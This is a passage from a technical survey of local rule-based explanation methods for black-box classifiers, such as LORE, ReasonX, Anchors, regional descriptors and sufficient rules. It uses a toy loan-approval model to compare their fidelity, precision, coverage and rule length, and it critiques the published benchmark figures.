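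A rule can also be precise on the neighbourhood but much less precise elsewhere. Suppose the loan neighbourhood has 500 denied and 500 approved applicants. Because the fitness function favours the closest approvals, 480 of the approved applicants have incomes that are not low, and only 20 have low incomes with neither high debt nor a short history. A tree that splits only on income misclassifies only those 20, so its fidelity is 0.98. Its rule {A} is right for 500 of the 520 neighbours it covers, a precision of 0.96, but its precision among all 16 equally common applicants is 3/4. A tree grown without limits would also separate the 20 exceptions, but pruning or a depth limit can leave only the first split.

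The table shows the agreement between the tree and the black box, as measured by Guidotti and colleagues in 2018 and averaged over three datasets (personal income, re-arrest and German credit) and three types of black box. The first figure tends to overstate agreement, because it was measured on the neighbours used to train the tree. The figures for sets of neighbours are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, and the others are the share of cases in which the tree and the black box agreed.

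| Inputs on which the tree and the black box are compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All neighbours | 0.993 |
| Inputs covered by the factual rule | 0.959 |
| The instance itself | 0.962 |
| Inputs covered by the counterfactual rules | 0.756 |
| The altered input built from a counterfactual rule | 0.588 |

In about 4% of cases, the tree and the black box made opposite predictions for the instance, so the "factual" rule explained a prediction that the black box had not made. The counterfactuals were much less reliable, with about 41% of the altered inputs not getting the expected prediction from the black box. These inputs lie just across the tree's boundary, so a small error in that boundary's position can put them on the wrong side of the black box's boundary.

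The 2019 experiments gave better results. LORE's altered inputs worked in 78% of cases on the German credit data and 87% on the re-arrest data. A competing method, which searches for a single altered input instead of a rule, succeeded in 31% and 80%. On the credit data, its counterfactuals also differed from the instance in 14.8 conditions on average, compared with 1.5 for LORE's. Even so, a bank that passed on LORE's advice without checking it would mislead about one applicant in five. The 2022 version of LORE does this check, which takes one query per altered input.

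### How much the neighbourhood matters

Guidotti and colleagues compared LORE with a single global tree trained on all the instances to be explained. On the re-arrest data, the local trees were shallower, with an average depth of 4.7 compared with 12 for the global tree. They also had higher agreement on the inputs covered by the factual rule, at 0.937 compared with 0.857. On the credit data, agreement was 0.920 for the local trees and 0.824 for the global tree.

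They also tried other ways of making a neighbourhood. Using only the 100 nearest real cases gave an agreement of 0.894 on the inputs covered by the factual rule, and adding random inputs raised it to 0.920. Balancing the two predictions by repeating cases from the rarer one raised it to 0.953, close to the genetic algorithm's 0.959. For factual rules, most of the benefit seems to come from having enough examples of both predictions. The genetic algorithm made more difference to the altered inputs, 59% of which worked, compared with 49% for the balanced random neighbourhood.

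LORE gave more consistent rules than Anchors. The researchers explained each instance ten times and measured how much the sets of features in the ten rules overlapped, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical sets. LORE scored higher in all nine combinations of dataset and model, by between 0.01 and 0.50. Its rules also had higher coverage.

The results on precision are harder to interpret. Guidotti and colleagues called the precision of Anchors and LORE very similar in 2018, but concluded in 2019 that Anchors was more precise but less general and less stable. They computed precision on the neighbourhood, and the two methods draw their artificial inputs differently. Since precision depends on the distribution of inputs, we cannot tell from these figures which method describes the black box better.

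### Merging several trees

Because the genetic algorithm is random, two runs of LORE can produce different rules for the same person. The 2022 version, LOREsa (for "stable and actionable"), reduces this variation by generating five neighbourhoods and training a tree on each. It then merges the trees into one that gives every input the class they assign together, and removes splits whose leaves all have the same class. If the merged tree and the black box assign the instance different classes, the program starts again, which happened in 0.4% of cases.

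LOREsa also changes the fitness functions. When the black box supplies probabilities, the functions compare those instead of only checking whether the predicted class is the same, so a neighbour with a 0.51 probability of denial is no longer treated the same as one with a probability of 0.99.

"Actionable" means that the user can set limits on the counterfactual rules, such as requiring age and sex to stay the same. If the loan applicant's income is fixed, the program discards the path "income not low" and returns the one about debt and credit history. Such limits make the advice require more changes. On the income data, the average rose from 1.3 to 2.2 when age, race, sex, native country and marital status had to stay fixed.

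Guidotti and colleagues tested LOREsa on ten tabular datasets and on images, text and medical records with several labels, using four types of black box. To test whether merging the trees was worthwhile, they also built a variant that instead pools the five neighbourhoods, labels the points in each with that neighbourhood's own tree, and trains one final tree on the result. In the table's two rows on change, lower values mean more stable explanations.

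| Average result | Anchors | LORE | LOREsa | Variant without merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions per rule | 4.95 | 4.92 | 3.99 | 5.11 |
| Change between similar instances | 0.174 | 0.123 | 0.073 | 0.083 |
| Change between runs on one instance | 0.651 | 0.259 | 0.107 | 0.107 |
| Coverage | 0.284 | 0.492 | 0.742 | 0.485 |
| Precision | 0.912 | 0.993 | 0.772 | 0.998 |

LOREsa's explanations were more stable than LORE's, and its rules were about one condition shorter and had about 50% higher coverage. But their precision fell from 0.993 to 0.772, so the black box disagreed with an average rule on almost a quarter of the neighbours that satisfied it. Guidotti and colleagues write that LOREsa beats Anchors on both coverage and precision, which contradicts their own figures. They attribute the wider coverage to less overfitting, but rules with that many exceptions may be too broad.

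The variant without merging had a precision of 0.998 and was just as stable between runs and nearly as stable between similar instances, so stability did not require the loss of precision. Its rules were longer and covered less. The 0.772 is somewhat doubtful, however, because an appendix reports precision between 0.96 and 1.00 for LOREsa on three of the datasets. Either the other datasets were much harder or the two calculations differ.

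Another experiment used black boxes with known rules. The researchers generated 700 artificial datasets with between 2 and 128 features, some of them pure noise, and converted a decision tree for each dataset into a set of rules. They compared the features named in each explanation with those in the true rule. LOREsa did better than the other methods with up to 16 features, and about as well as LIME and SHAP with more. The score depends only on which features an explanation names, so a rule with the right features but the wrong cut-offs would get a perfect score.

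Explanations took 316 seconds on average. When the black box was a support vector machine, LOREsa took about 8 seconds on both the re-arrest and credit data and 62 on the income data. Anchors took 4 seconds on the re-arrest data, 3 on the credit data and 102 on the income data. The genetic algorithm accounted for over 90% of LOREsa's time. The algorithm's ten runs (two for each neighbourhood) are independent, so they could run in parallel.

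### Other neighbourhoods and slanted splits

LOREsa draws random values for each feature separately. Guidotti and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting inputs may not respect relationships between features, such as age and education. The neighbourhood can then contain a 17-year-old with a doctorate, and the tree may use some of its splits to describe the black box's predictions for such inputs.

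Two other methods keep the local tree but change the data or the splits. In EXPLAN (2020), Rasouli and Yu treat choosing a representative neighbourhood as the main difficulty. EXPLAN generates a dense set of artificial inputs, selects representative ones, balances how many receive each of the two predictions, and then trains the tree. LUX (Bobek and Nalepa, 2023) limits artificial data and instead looks for dense clusters of real cases that matter most for the decision boundary.

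LUX also allows oblique splits, which combine several features in one condition. Suppose a bank denies loans to everyone whose debt is more than half their income. An ordinary tree compares one feature at a time with a fixed number, so it can only approximate this boundary with many small steps. A rule from such a tree is either long or wrong near the boundary. One oblique split expresses the policy exactly, though a condition with several features and weights may be harder to understand than "income is at most 900".

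### Querying the tree with ReasonX

ReasonX, the tool that State and colleagues describe, starts from a finished decision tree, which can be the model itself or a global or local surrogate for it. The program translates each path into linear inequalities, and users can add their own, such as "age may not decrease". A solver then finds the paths that satisfy all the inequalities. Users can also leave some features unspecified to ask about a group, for example everyone aged 19 or under.

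Users of ReasonX can set a minimum confidence, which for a surrogate is the fidelity in the leaf that supplies the rule. If the leaf falls below that minimum, or if the tree disagrees with the black box about the instance, ReasonX returns no factual rule. This avoids rules from low-fidelity leaves in trees that are faithful overall, but some people get no explanation.

State and colleagues compared ReasonX with Anchors on 100 people from the income data. The black box was an ensemble of boosted trees, and ReasonX used a global surrogate. The table shows results for the lowest and highest confidence they required, with surrogates three and five levels deep.

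| Method | Required confidence | People given a rule | Conditions | Precision | Coverage | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 0.80 | 100% | 1.62 | 0.887 | 0.234 | 0.293 |
| Anchors | 0.95 | 100% | 2.66 | 0.930 | 0.174 | 0.303 |
| ReasonX, depth 3 | 0.80 | 81% | 2.98 | 0.964 | 0.607 | 0.015 |
| ReasonX, depth 3 | 0.95 | 70% | 2.97 | 0.979 | 0.694 | 0.009 |
| ReasonX, depth 5 | 0.80 | 92% | 4.17 | 0.967 | 0.511 | 0.016 |
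| ReasonX, depth 5 | 0.95 | 76% | 4.00 | 0.988 | 0.602 | 0.010 |

The ReasonX rules were longer, but they were more precise and covered far more people. However, these averages leave out everyone for whom ReasonX gave no rule, and those are likely to be the harder cases. Its average coverage rose when the required confidence went up because the program dropped the people in less reliable leaves, leaving those in large, easy ones. The individual rules did not become more general. A fairer test would compare the two methods only on the people for whom both gave a rule.

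ReasonX was at least 18 times as fast, but the times exclude training the surrogate. The comparison is reasonable for a bank that explains thousands of decisions with a global surrogate, because the bank needs to train it only once. A local surrogate would need a new neighbourhood and a new tree for every applicant.

Deeper trees matched the black box somewhat better. On the income data, the global surrogate's fidelity was 0.921 at depth 3, 0.940 at depth 4 and 0.948 at depth 5. The number of leaves grew exponentially with depth and the rules became longer, so limiting depth is one way to keep rules short. Local trees reached high fidelity with only a few levels and improved little with more.

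State and colleagues also compared global and local surrogates of depth 3 on five credit and income datasets. The local surrogates had higher fidelity on four of them, including the German credit data (0.952 against 0.767). The exception was Give Me Some Credit, a dataset about borrowers in financial distress, where local fidelity was 0.874 and global fidelity was 0.983. About 93% of the people in that dataset belong to one class, so a global tree can score well there by getting the common prediction right. State and colleagues also tested the local trees on artificial neighbours but the global trees on real people.

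High local fidelity did not guarantee a useful counterfactual. When ReasonX used local surrogates on the German credit data, it found counterfactual rules for only 65% of people. State and colleagues attribute this to neighbourhoods that were too narrow to reach the decision boundary. LORE's second fitness function is meant to prevent such narrow neighbourhoods.

ReasonX can test a counterfactual rule taken from a surrogate directly on the black box. It draws 10,000 inputs uniformly from the region that the rule describes and reports the share that get the stated prediction, which was 0.998 in one example. The test works only if the rule fixes every categorical feature and sets limits on every numerical one. The test is useful because users often narrow a rule with their own conditions. Narrowing a correct rule cannot make it wrong, but if a rule has exceptions, they may make up a larger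 share of the narrower region.

On the income data, the factual rules from local surrogates averaged only 1.27 conditions, compared with 2.98 for the global surrogate. State and colleagues built the local neighbourhoods by holding work class, race, sex and education fixed and varying the other features within one standard deviation. A tree cannot split on a feature that never changes, so none of these four could appear in a rule, even if the black box relied on them. The rules were short partly because they left out these fixed conditions. Nobody had tested whether a rule also held for people of a different sex or education.

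## Methods that search directly for a region with one prediction

A rule about numerical features describes a box. For example, "income is at most 900 and debt is between 5,000 and 12,000" marks out a rectangle on a chart of income against debt. Each further condition limits the box in another direction, and a feature that the rule doesn't mention keeps its full range. For a categorical feature, the side of the box is a set of allowed categories. LORE's rules are also boxes, but its tree places their sides to separate the predictions across a whole neighbourhood. Several methods instead look for the largest box around the instance in which the black box always makes the same prediction. A perfect search would return a correct rule with the highest possible coverage.

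### Boxes that cannot grow

*Interpretable Regional Descriptors* (Dandl, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a 22-year-old woman who asks a bank for €4,000 to buy a car. A model rates her as a moderate risk, so the bank refuses. The paper's method returns a box that contains her and in which, as far as the method can check, the model rates everybody as a moderate risk. The table shows part of the box and how far each feature could move if nothing else changed.

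| Feature | Customer | Range in the box | Range if nothing else changes | Full range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 22 | 19–22 | 19–75 | 19–75 |
| Credit amount | 4,000 | 4,000–5,389 | 2,127–8,424 | 276–18,424 |
| Loan duration | 30 | 26–33 | 6–44 | 6–72 |
| Housing | rent | rent | any | own, free, rent |
| Savings | little | any | any | little, moderate, rich |

The box supports "even if" statements, such as that the bank would still refuse her even if she had moderate savings and a highly skilled job. Leaving the box does not necessarily change the decision. The box stops at age 22, but turning 23 would not get her the loan, because age alone makes no difference anywhere between 19 and 75. The age limit is there because the other features in the box can vary at the same time.

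Formally, the search is for the box B that solves

$$\max_{B}\ \text{coverage}(B) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{precision}(B) = 1 \ \text{ and } \ x \in B$$

Maximality is a weaker property. A box is maximal if moving any of its numerical limits outwards, or adding any category, would lower its precision below 1. For yes/no features, a box without exceptions is maximal exactly when its rule has no redundant condition. In the loan model, {A, B} and {A, C} are both maximal, but {A, B, C} can still grow to include people without a short credit history. For numerical features, maximality also means that no cut-off is tighter than necessary.

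A maximal box is not always the largest. For the bankrupt applicant discussed earlier, "if bankrupt, then deny" is maximal and covers 1% of applicants, while {A, B} covers 25%. Dandl and colleagues cite a 2002 proof by Eckstein and colleagues that finding the largest box is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case when there are many features.

Maximality is useful because a maximal box provably leaves unrestricted every feature that the model ignores. Suppose a box without exceptions restricted home ownership, which the loan model ignores. Removing the restriction would add only applicants who get the same prediction as someone already in the box, so the precision would stay at 1 and the original box could not have been maximal. A maximal box can also leave unrestricted a feature that the model uses, as {A, B} does with credit history. A companion theorem is that a box without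 exceptions must restrict any feature that can change the instance's prediction by itself, such as income in the loan model.

### Growing and shrinking a box

The program begins by changing one feature at a time to find how far each can move before the prediction changes. These ranges form a starting box, and Dandl and colleagues prove that every box that solves the problem lies inside it. For the loan applicant, income is the only feature that alters the decision when changed alone, so the starting box is {A}. Its precision is 3/4, and it contains both {A, B} and {A, C}.

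Dandl and colleagues then adapt three older algorithms. MaxBox shrinks the starting box. It picks a data point in the box with a different prediction, considers every way to exclude that point by moving one side, and drops any line of search that can no longer beat the best box so far. PRIM also shrinks the box, by removing slices that each hold about 5% of the points. Once no points with a different prediction remain, it adds back slices that contain none. MAIRE expands the box outwards from the instance, adjusting all the sides a little at a time, guided by a smooth approximation of coverage.

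All three test a box on a finite set of points, so they can miss exceptions inside it. An optional last step draws new inputs, removes parts of the box that contain exceptions, and extends the box where the new inputs show none.

The benchmark used six datasets, four models per dataset and five instances per model. It included Anchors for comparison, with a required precision of 1 and numerical features cut into 20 ranges. The table shows how often the boxes were maximal when the methods worked from the training data.

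| Algorithm | Maximal, judged on training data | Maximal, judged on new inputs | Queries | Maximal on new inputs after the last step | Queries with the last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxBox | 60% | 6% | 184 | 41% | 55,769 |
| PRIM | 42% | 18% | 184 | 39% | 46,070 |
| MAIRE | 18% | 4% | 184 | 41% | 68,126 |
| Anchors | 27% | 16% | 26,402 | 40% | 94,448 |

In 60% of cases, MaxBox found a box that could not be expanded when checked against the known rows, but tests on new inputs showed that nearly all of these boxes could still be expanded. Even after tens of thousands of extra queries, fewer than half of the boxes were maximal. The theorem about ignored features therefore doesn't apply to most of the boxes that people would see, and such a box may include a condition on a feature that the model never uses.

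Dandl and colleagues write that all three algorithms beat Anchors on coverage, precision and number of queries, but they found no significant difference in coverage between Anchors and any of the three on the training data. The comparison also required a precision of 1, which is an unusual setting for Anchors.

### Testing the purity of a large box

Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2024), in *Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations*, add a statistical test. They aim to show where a surrogate, such as LIME's linear model, agrees with the black box. They measure the size of a box by its volume and define its purity as the share of that volume in which the surrogate and the black box agree. A rule is the special case in which the surrogate makes the same prediction everywhere, and its purity is its precision under a uniform distribution inside the box.

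They first prove a limit on any search that can only query the model. Take two features that run from 0 to 1, and suppose that an explanation holds in a small square in one corner. It may also hold in a strip to the right of the square, or in a strip above it, and a query in one strip reveals nothing about the other. With D features, the number of possible extensions of this kind is

$$K = \binom{D}{\lfloor D/2 \rfloor}$$

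Each query can rule out only one of them, so a program needs K/2 queries on average to find the one that holds. K is 252 for 10 features, 184,756 for 20 and about 155 million for 30. Havasi and colleagues call finding the largest box infeasible with 10 to 30 features. Because 252 queries are few, the bound alone supports this only towards the upper end of that range, and only for models as hard to search as those in the proof.

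Their algorithm finds a large box, though not necessarily the largest, by solving smaller problems first. It starts with each feature alone, holding the others at the instance's values, and finds how far that feature can vary. It then combines features into larger groups, using the ranges found for two groups to limit the search for the combined group. It adds features one by one so that the search space grows gradually. Limiting the space matters because a few thousand random points leave most of a 30-dimensional space empty. Havasi and colleagues note that searching all the features at once almost always produces a box with a purity near zero.

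At each step, the program does the following:

1. It draws inputs at random until it has 100 for which the explanation holds, and keeps those for which it fails.
2. It uses a version of MaxBox to find a box that contains the instance, many of the good points and none of the bad ones.
3. It draws M new inputs from that box and queries the model on each. If the explanation holds for all of them, the box passes. If it fails for any, the program adds the failures to the bad points and returns to step 2.

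The number of new inputs is

$$M = \left\lceil \frac{\ln \delta_i}{\ln \rho} \right\rceil$$

where ρ is the required purity and δᵢ is the permitted chance of error in the i-th test. If the purity were below ρ, the chance of M successes in a row would be less than ρ to the power of M, which is at most δᵢ. The values of δᵢ shrink from test to test so that they add up to the overall limit δ. With ρ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the first test takes about 500 inputs and the hundredth about 1,340. Seldon's code for Anchors, by contrast, repeats its test without making it stricter.

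A single failure sends the program back to step 2, so the boxes are purer than they have to be. Havasi and colleagues asked for 99% purity and measured around 99.99%. But even one wrong input in 10,000 allowed boxes far larger than any correct rule. In a test with 30 features, they could calculate the volume of the largest box without exceptions. With the usual settings, the program returned boxes about 25 times as large, which must therefore contain exceptions.

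With a linear surrogate and a random forest as the black box, a search took about 16,000 queries on a dataset with 4 features, 52,000 with 10 and 245,000 with 30. The number of queries grows much more slowly than in the theorem because the search doesn't have to find the largest box. A simpler search that expanded the box's sides step by step used 1.7 million queries with 30 features and found much smaller boxes.

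A box's volume is a questionable measure of its usefulness, because most of a high-dimensional box may contain no real cases. Havasi and colleagues therefore also generated clusters of points and measured the share of the instance's cluster that fell inside the box. With a linear surrogate, the share was 82% with 2 features and 53% with 10. When the black box was a neural network, the shares were 79% and 32%.

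The search also assumes that the best box for several features lies inside the best box for any subset of them. If this is false, the program may miss a larger box, but the purity test is still valid.

A cube is much easier to search for than a box with independent sides, because it has only one width. In *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024) look for the largest cube centred on the instance within which an explanation stays accurate, with a fixed limit on queries for each cube they try. They tested the method on artificial data with up to 10,000 features and on images with more than 40,000. On the artificial data with 1,000 features and a limit of 10,000 queries, they found half-widths between 0.0009 and 0.001, where the correct half-width was 0.001. The drawback is that every feature gets the same range, so one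 sensitive feature keeps the whole cube small, and a feature that has no effect on the model's output is restricted as tightly as the rest.

### Sufficient rules: features first, then the box

Amoukou and Brunel (2021), in *Consistent Sufficient Explanations and Minimal Local Rules*, choose the features before they draw the box. They judge a set of features S by its same-decision probability (SDP):

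$$\text{SDP}_S(x) = P\big(f(X) = f(x) \mid X_S = x_S\big)$$

The same decision probability (SDP) of a set of features S is the chance that the prediction stays the same when the features in S keep the instance's values and the other features vary as they do in the data. For the loan applicant, the SDP is 3/4 for income alone and 1 for income and debt together. A set is a sufficient explanation if its SDP reaches a threshold π, usually 0.9, and no smaller subset does.

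The loan applicant has two sufficient explanations, {A, B} and {A, C}. Anchors and LORE would report one of them, largely by chance. Amoukou and Brunel can also report the fraction of sufficient explanations that include each feature, which is 1 for income, 1/2 each for debt and credit history, and 0 for home ownership. The applicant then learns that income was essential and that either debt or credit history was enough to complete an explanation.

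The SDP depends on the data distribution, so it can be high for a rule that does not hold for every possible input to the model. For example, high debt alone is a sufficient explanation at the bank where everyone with high debt also has a low income.

To estimate the SDP, Amoukou and Brunel use a random forest, a collection of decision trees each trained on a different random sample of the data. The instance passes down every tree, but at a split on a feature outside S it follows both branches, so it usually reaches several leaves. The program sends the training cases down the trees in the same way, and the estimate is the share with the instance's prediction among those that reach the same leaves as the instance. In the loan tree shown earlier, if S contains only income, the applicant reaches all three low-income leaves, as does everyone else with a low income, and 3/4 of them are denied.

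They prove that the estimate converges to the true probability as the data grows. The theorem gives no margin of error for a dataset of a given size, and it assumes an outcome with a continuous distribution, which a yes/no decision doesn't have. The number of possible sets doubles with each added feature, so the program considers only the ten features on which the forest splits most often, which leaves 1,024 sets to check. *Local and Regional Counterfactual Rules* (2022) uses the same estimator and shortlist to find counterfactual rules.

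The trees have already divided the feature space into small boxes, and the estimated SDP is constant within each. To turn a set of features into a rule, the program starts with the box that contains the instance and merges it with neighbours whose SDP also reaches π, aiming for the largest rectangle. The program doesn't need ranges fixed in advance. In one example, the outcome was the sum of two features if a fifth feature was positive and the sum of two others if not. The rule showed that the fifth feature mattered because of its sign, which the set of features alone did not show.

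The SDP has to meet the threshold at every point of the rectangle, whereas the precision of an anchor is an average. Suppose a model denies everyone who owes more than 12,000, and debts are spread evenly. The rule "debt is between 11,900 and 14,000" has a precision of 0.952, which satisfies the usual threshold for Anchors. But everyone who owes between 11,900 and 12,000 gets a loan, so the SDP there is 0 and a sufficient rule cannot extend below 12,000. The stricter requirement still allows exceptions that depend on features outside the rule. For example, {A} passes with an SDP of 0.96 when high debt and short history each occur with probability 0.8.

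### The synthetic test against Anchors

Amoukou and Brunel compared their rules with anchors on artificial data. Two features, X₁ and X₂, place each point on one of two interlocking half-moons, which determines its label. Another 100 features follow a correlated normal distribution. The label flips whenever the first, Z₁, is above 0, so only 3 of the 102 features matter. A random forest learned to predict the labels almost perfectly, and both methods explained its predictions for 1,000 test cases with a threshold of 0.95.

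| | Sufficient rules | Anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rule length | 2 | 10 |
| False discovery rate | 3% | 48% |
| True positive rate | 100% | 80% |

The false discovery rate is the share of features in an explanation that are irrelevant, and the true positive rate is the share of relevant features that the explanation includes. For one instance, the anchor had five conditions, three of them on noise features. For a second instance very close to the first, the anchor included two other noise features. Both instances had the same two sufficient explanations, X₁ with Z₁ and X₂ with Z₁.

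The anchors must have varied widely in length. Only three features matter, so at least 70% of the features in a ten-feature rule must be irrelevant. The false discovery rate could average 48% only if many anchors were much shorter than ten features and a minority were very long. A two-feature rule can't include all three features that determine the labels, so a true positive rate of 100% must refer either to the features that each instance needs or to all of its explanations combined. If it refers to the features that each instance needs, an anchor containing X₁, X₂ and Z₁ scores worse for including a feature that the model does use.

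Several parts of the design favour sufficient rules:

- The black box was a random forest, and the method takes its estimates from a random forest. In the main experiments of Amoukou and Brunel, it was the very forest under explanation. Their method could then use the model's own cut-offs, while Anchors could only query it.
- The shortlist of ten features removes 92 of the 102 before the search starts. With 99 noise features in the data, this is a large advantage over Anchors, which has to consider them all.
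- X₁ and X₂ depend on each other strongly. Anchors mixes values from different rows, so it queries the forest on points that lie on neither half-moon and may need extra conditions to exclude them. Sufficient rules have to hold only for the kind of points that occur in the data.

The scores also measure only which features a rule names, not how many exceptions the 1,000 rules had. In the example they plotted, Amoukou and Brunel noticed that one side of a rectangle was slightly out of place and attributed this to the forest's estimate. The test is good evidence that Anchors includes irrelevant conditions when there are many noise features, but it does not show that the shorter rules are true more often.

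### What each method certifies

| Method | What it certifies | Distribution of inputs | Queries for one explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | Average precision of at least τ, with a set probability | Perturbed rows | 26,402 in the regional-descriptor benchmark |
| Regional descriptors | No known exception among the points tried | Training data, or uniform in the starting box | 184, or about 46,000 to 68,000 with the last step |
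| Guarantee regions | Purity of at least 99%, with 99% confidence | Uniform in the final box | About 16,000 to 245,000 for 4 to 30 features |
| Sufficient rules | An estimated SDP of at least π at every point of the box | The data | None, once the forest has the model's predictions |

None of these certifies a correct rule, and a box can pass under one distribution and fail under another. For example, the model that denies everyone who owes more than 12,000 might be explained by the rule "debt is between 11,900 and 21,900". Under a uniform distribution, the rule's purity is 99%. But if a popular loan leaves many customers owing 11,950, they might make up a tenth of the applicants in the box, and the rule would be wrong for all of them. The data distribution is better for a bank that wants to know how its model treats actual customers. An auditor looking for odd behaviour in rare cases would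 find uniform sampling more useful, because it reaches combinations that the records lack.

Sufficient rules take the least computation per explanation, but they rely on the forest's estimates. If the black box is a neural network, the forest is a surrogate, and its errors can misplace the region's boundaries, just as the errors of LORE's tree can. Guarantee regions avoid this by testing the black box itself, which takes thousands of queries for every customer.

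A program that can use the model's internals can find a region with one prediction by logic instead of sampling. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (2023) defines a box whose sides are as wide as possible while the prediction provably stays the same. *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (2026) computes the limits of such a box by solving an optimisation problem for each side.

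A large box can still take a long rule to describe. The box for the 22-year-old customer restricts six of her nine features, and a guarantee region can limit all 30 features of a dataset. Fixing features in advance, which Dandl and colleagues call a sparsity constraint, makes the search easier, but each fixed feature adds a condition that a person must meet for the rule to apply.

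## How rules are kept short, and what that does to correctness

A rule that restricts thirty features is of little use to a refused borrower, even if it is correct. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) cite psychological studies in which people could hold about seven separate items in short-term memory but could reason about only four or five that interact. There are four ways to keep explanations within limits like these:

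- The search can try short rules first and stop at the first one that is precise enough, as Anchors does.
- The user can set a hard limit on the number of conditions, or on the depth of the tree that supplies the rule.
- The program can subtract a penalty for length from each rule's score, with a weight λ that sets the size of the penalty.
- The developer can train the model itself so that short explanations of its decisions exist.

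Search order does not guarantee a short rule. An anchor gains conditions until it reaches the precision threshold, which is why the borderline case described earlier has nine. A depth limit guarantees short rules but makes the surrogate somewhat less faithful, as in the ReasonX tests.

### What a length penalty does to the loan rule

Suppose a program gives each rule the score

$$\text{score}(R) = \text{precision}(R) - \lambda \cdot \text{length}(R)$$

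and returns the rule with the highest score. In the loan model, {A, B} has a precision of 1, {A} has 3/4, and a rule with no conditions has 3/8, the share of all applicants that the bank denies. The table shows their scores for three values of λ. ({A, C} always ties with {A, B}.)

| λ | No conditions | {A} | {A, B} | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.375 | 0.65 | 0.80 | {A, B} |
| 0.3 | 0.375 | 0.45 | 0.40 | {A} |
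| 0.4 | 0.375 | 0.35 | 0.20 | No conditions |

A condition stays in the rule only if it raises precision by more than λ. High debt raises precision from 3/4 to 1, so the correct rule {A, B} wins when λ is below 0.25. Low income raises it from 3/8 to 3/4, so {A} wins when λ is between 0.25 and 0.375. Above that, the empty rule wins, which gives the applicant no reason for the denial.

In the middle range, the program returns a false rule even though a correct one is only one condition longer, and the applicant cannot tell that the rule is false.

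The safe range for λ also depends on who applies. If high debt and short history each occur with probability 0.8, {A} has a precision of 0.96. Adding high debt raises the precision by only 0.04, so a λ of 0.05 is enough to produce the false rule. If they each occur with probability 0.1, {A} has a precision of 0.19 and is never chosen, while {A, B} is chosen until λ reaches about 0.45. A bank could therefore choose a λ that works well at one branch but produces false rules at another, where more customers are in debt.

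When there are finitely many possible inputs and each has some chance of occurring, a small enough λ always leads to a correct rule. But how small λ has to be depends on how rare the exceptions are, and a user who knew that would already know which rules were correct.

### Fixing the precision or fixing the length

The alternative to a penalty is to fix one of the two quantities and optimise the other. A program can look for the shortest rule whose precision is at least τ, as the 2016 version of Anchors did:

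$$\min_R\ \text{length}(R) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{precision}(R) \ge \tau$$

With τ at 1 or 0.95, the loan applicant gets one of the two correct rules. The program returns {A} only if the user lowers τ to 0.75 or less, and in that case the user has agreed to one exception in four. A threshold below 1 still permits exceptions, but it states how many. If a case needs more conditions to reach the threshold, the rule gets longer, which anybody can see. (For large models, finding the shortest such rule can take an impractical amount of computation, as the next section explains.)

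The program can also look for the most precise rule with at most k conditions. The loan applicant then gets {A} if k is 1 and a correct rule if k is 2. The length limit is the same for everybody, but the error varies from person to person, so the applicant needs to see the error next to the rule. Koriche and colleagues give the example of an approved applicant for whom a correct rule might need six conditions, including citizenship and length of employment. A limit of two conditions might give "if income is at least 65,000 and debt is at most 30% of income, then approve", with an error of 0.02. The bank's explanation is true only if it includes that error.

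### Rules with no exceptions on file

A program can set the precision threshold at 1 if it checks rules only against a dataset. Shaposhnik and Rudin devised a method that finds the shortest rule with no exceptions in the data. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2018) applied it to about 10,000 credit records that the scoring company FICO released for a competition.

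The method treats the search as a set-cover problem. The program lists the conditions that the instance satisfies and finds which people with the opposite prediction each condition excludes. It then looks for the smallest set of conditions that excludes all of them. In the loan model, ten kinds of applicant get loans. The condition "low income" (A) excludes eight of them. The other two have low incomes but neither high debt nor a short history, so adding either B or C excludes both. The program returns {A, B} or {A, C}.

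The program finds these correct rules because all 16 kinds of applicant are on file. If the file contained nobody with a low income and no other problem, {A} alone would exclude every approved applicant, and the program would return it. Each missing person is one fewer for the rule to exclude, so gaps in the data can only make the shortest rule shorter or leave its length unchanged.

In one rule from the FICO data, the model predicts a high risk of default if a person's external risk score is below 63 and a measure of their revolving credit use is above 73. All 700 people in the data who met both conditions got that prediction. The shortest rules had fewer than three features on average and each took less than seven seconds to find, but 9.7% of them covered fewer than ten people.

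Chen and colleagues therefore added a second step that looks for the rule that covers the most people without exceeding a maximum length. They set the maximum to the shortest possible length for each person, then allowed one or two more features.

| Maximum length | Average number of features | Rules that cover fewer than ten people |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest possible | 2.9 | 4.7% |
| One more feature | 3.6 | 1.2% |
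| Two more features | 4.4 | 0.2% |

Longer rules covered more people, even though adding a condition to a rule can never increase its coverage. A higher limit lets the program replace one narrow condition with two broad ones, as when {A, B} replaces "if bankrupt, then deny".

Coverage matters because the people on file are the only evidence that the rule is right. If ten people chosen at random from those who satisfy a rule all get the same prediction, the rule's precision could still be as low as 0.74, at 95% confidence. With 700 people, the lower bound rises to 0.996. The true assurance is weaker in both cases because the program chose the rule for having no exceptions among these same people. For this reason, the team's online tool first looks for a rule that covers more than ten people, then lowers the requirement to five, and shows an error message if it still finds nothing.

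### The best rule with at most k conditions

In *Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming*, Koriche, Lagniez and colleagues (2024) let the user set the maximum number of conditions, k, and aim for the lowest error (1 minus precision) within that limit. Their program draws 1,000 inputs, queries the black box on each, and passes the results to a constraint solver, a general-purpose program that looks for the best combination of choices that obeys a list of constraints. Here, the choices are which of the instance's conditions to include, and the main constraint is the limit k.

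However, the solver minimises the error only indirectly. It treats the rule as a classifier that predicts "deny" for everyone the rule covers and "grant" for everyone else, and it minimises the number of wrong predictions. A denied applicant outside the rule therefore counts as a mistake, just like an approved applicant inside it. In the loan model, {A} makes two mistakes because it covers two approved applicants. {A, B} also makes two, because it does not cover the two denied applicants who have low incomes and short histories but little debt. The correct rule, {A, B}, thus scores no better than the false one, {A}, even when k is 2.

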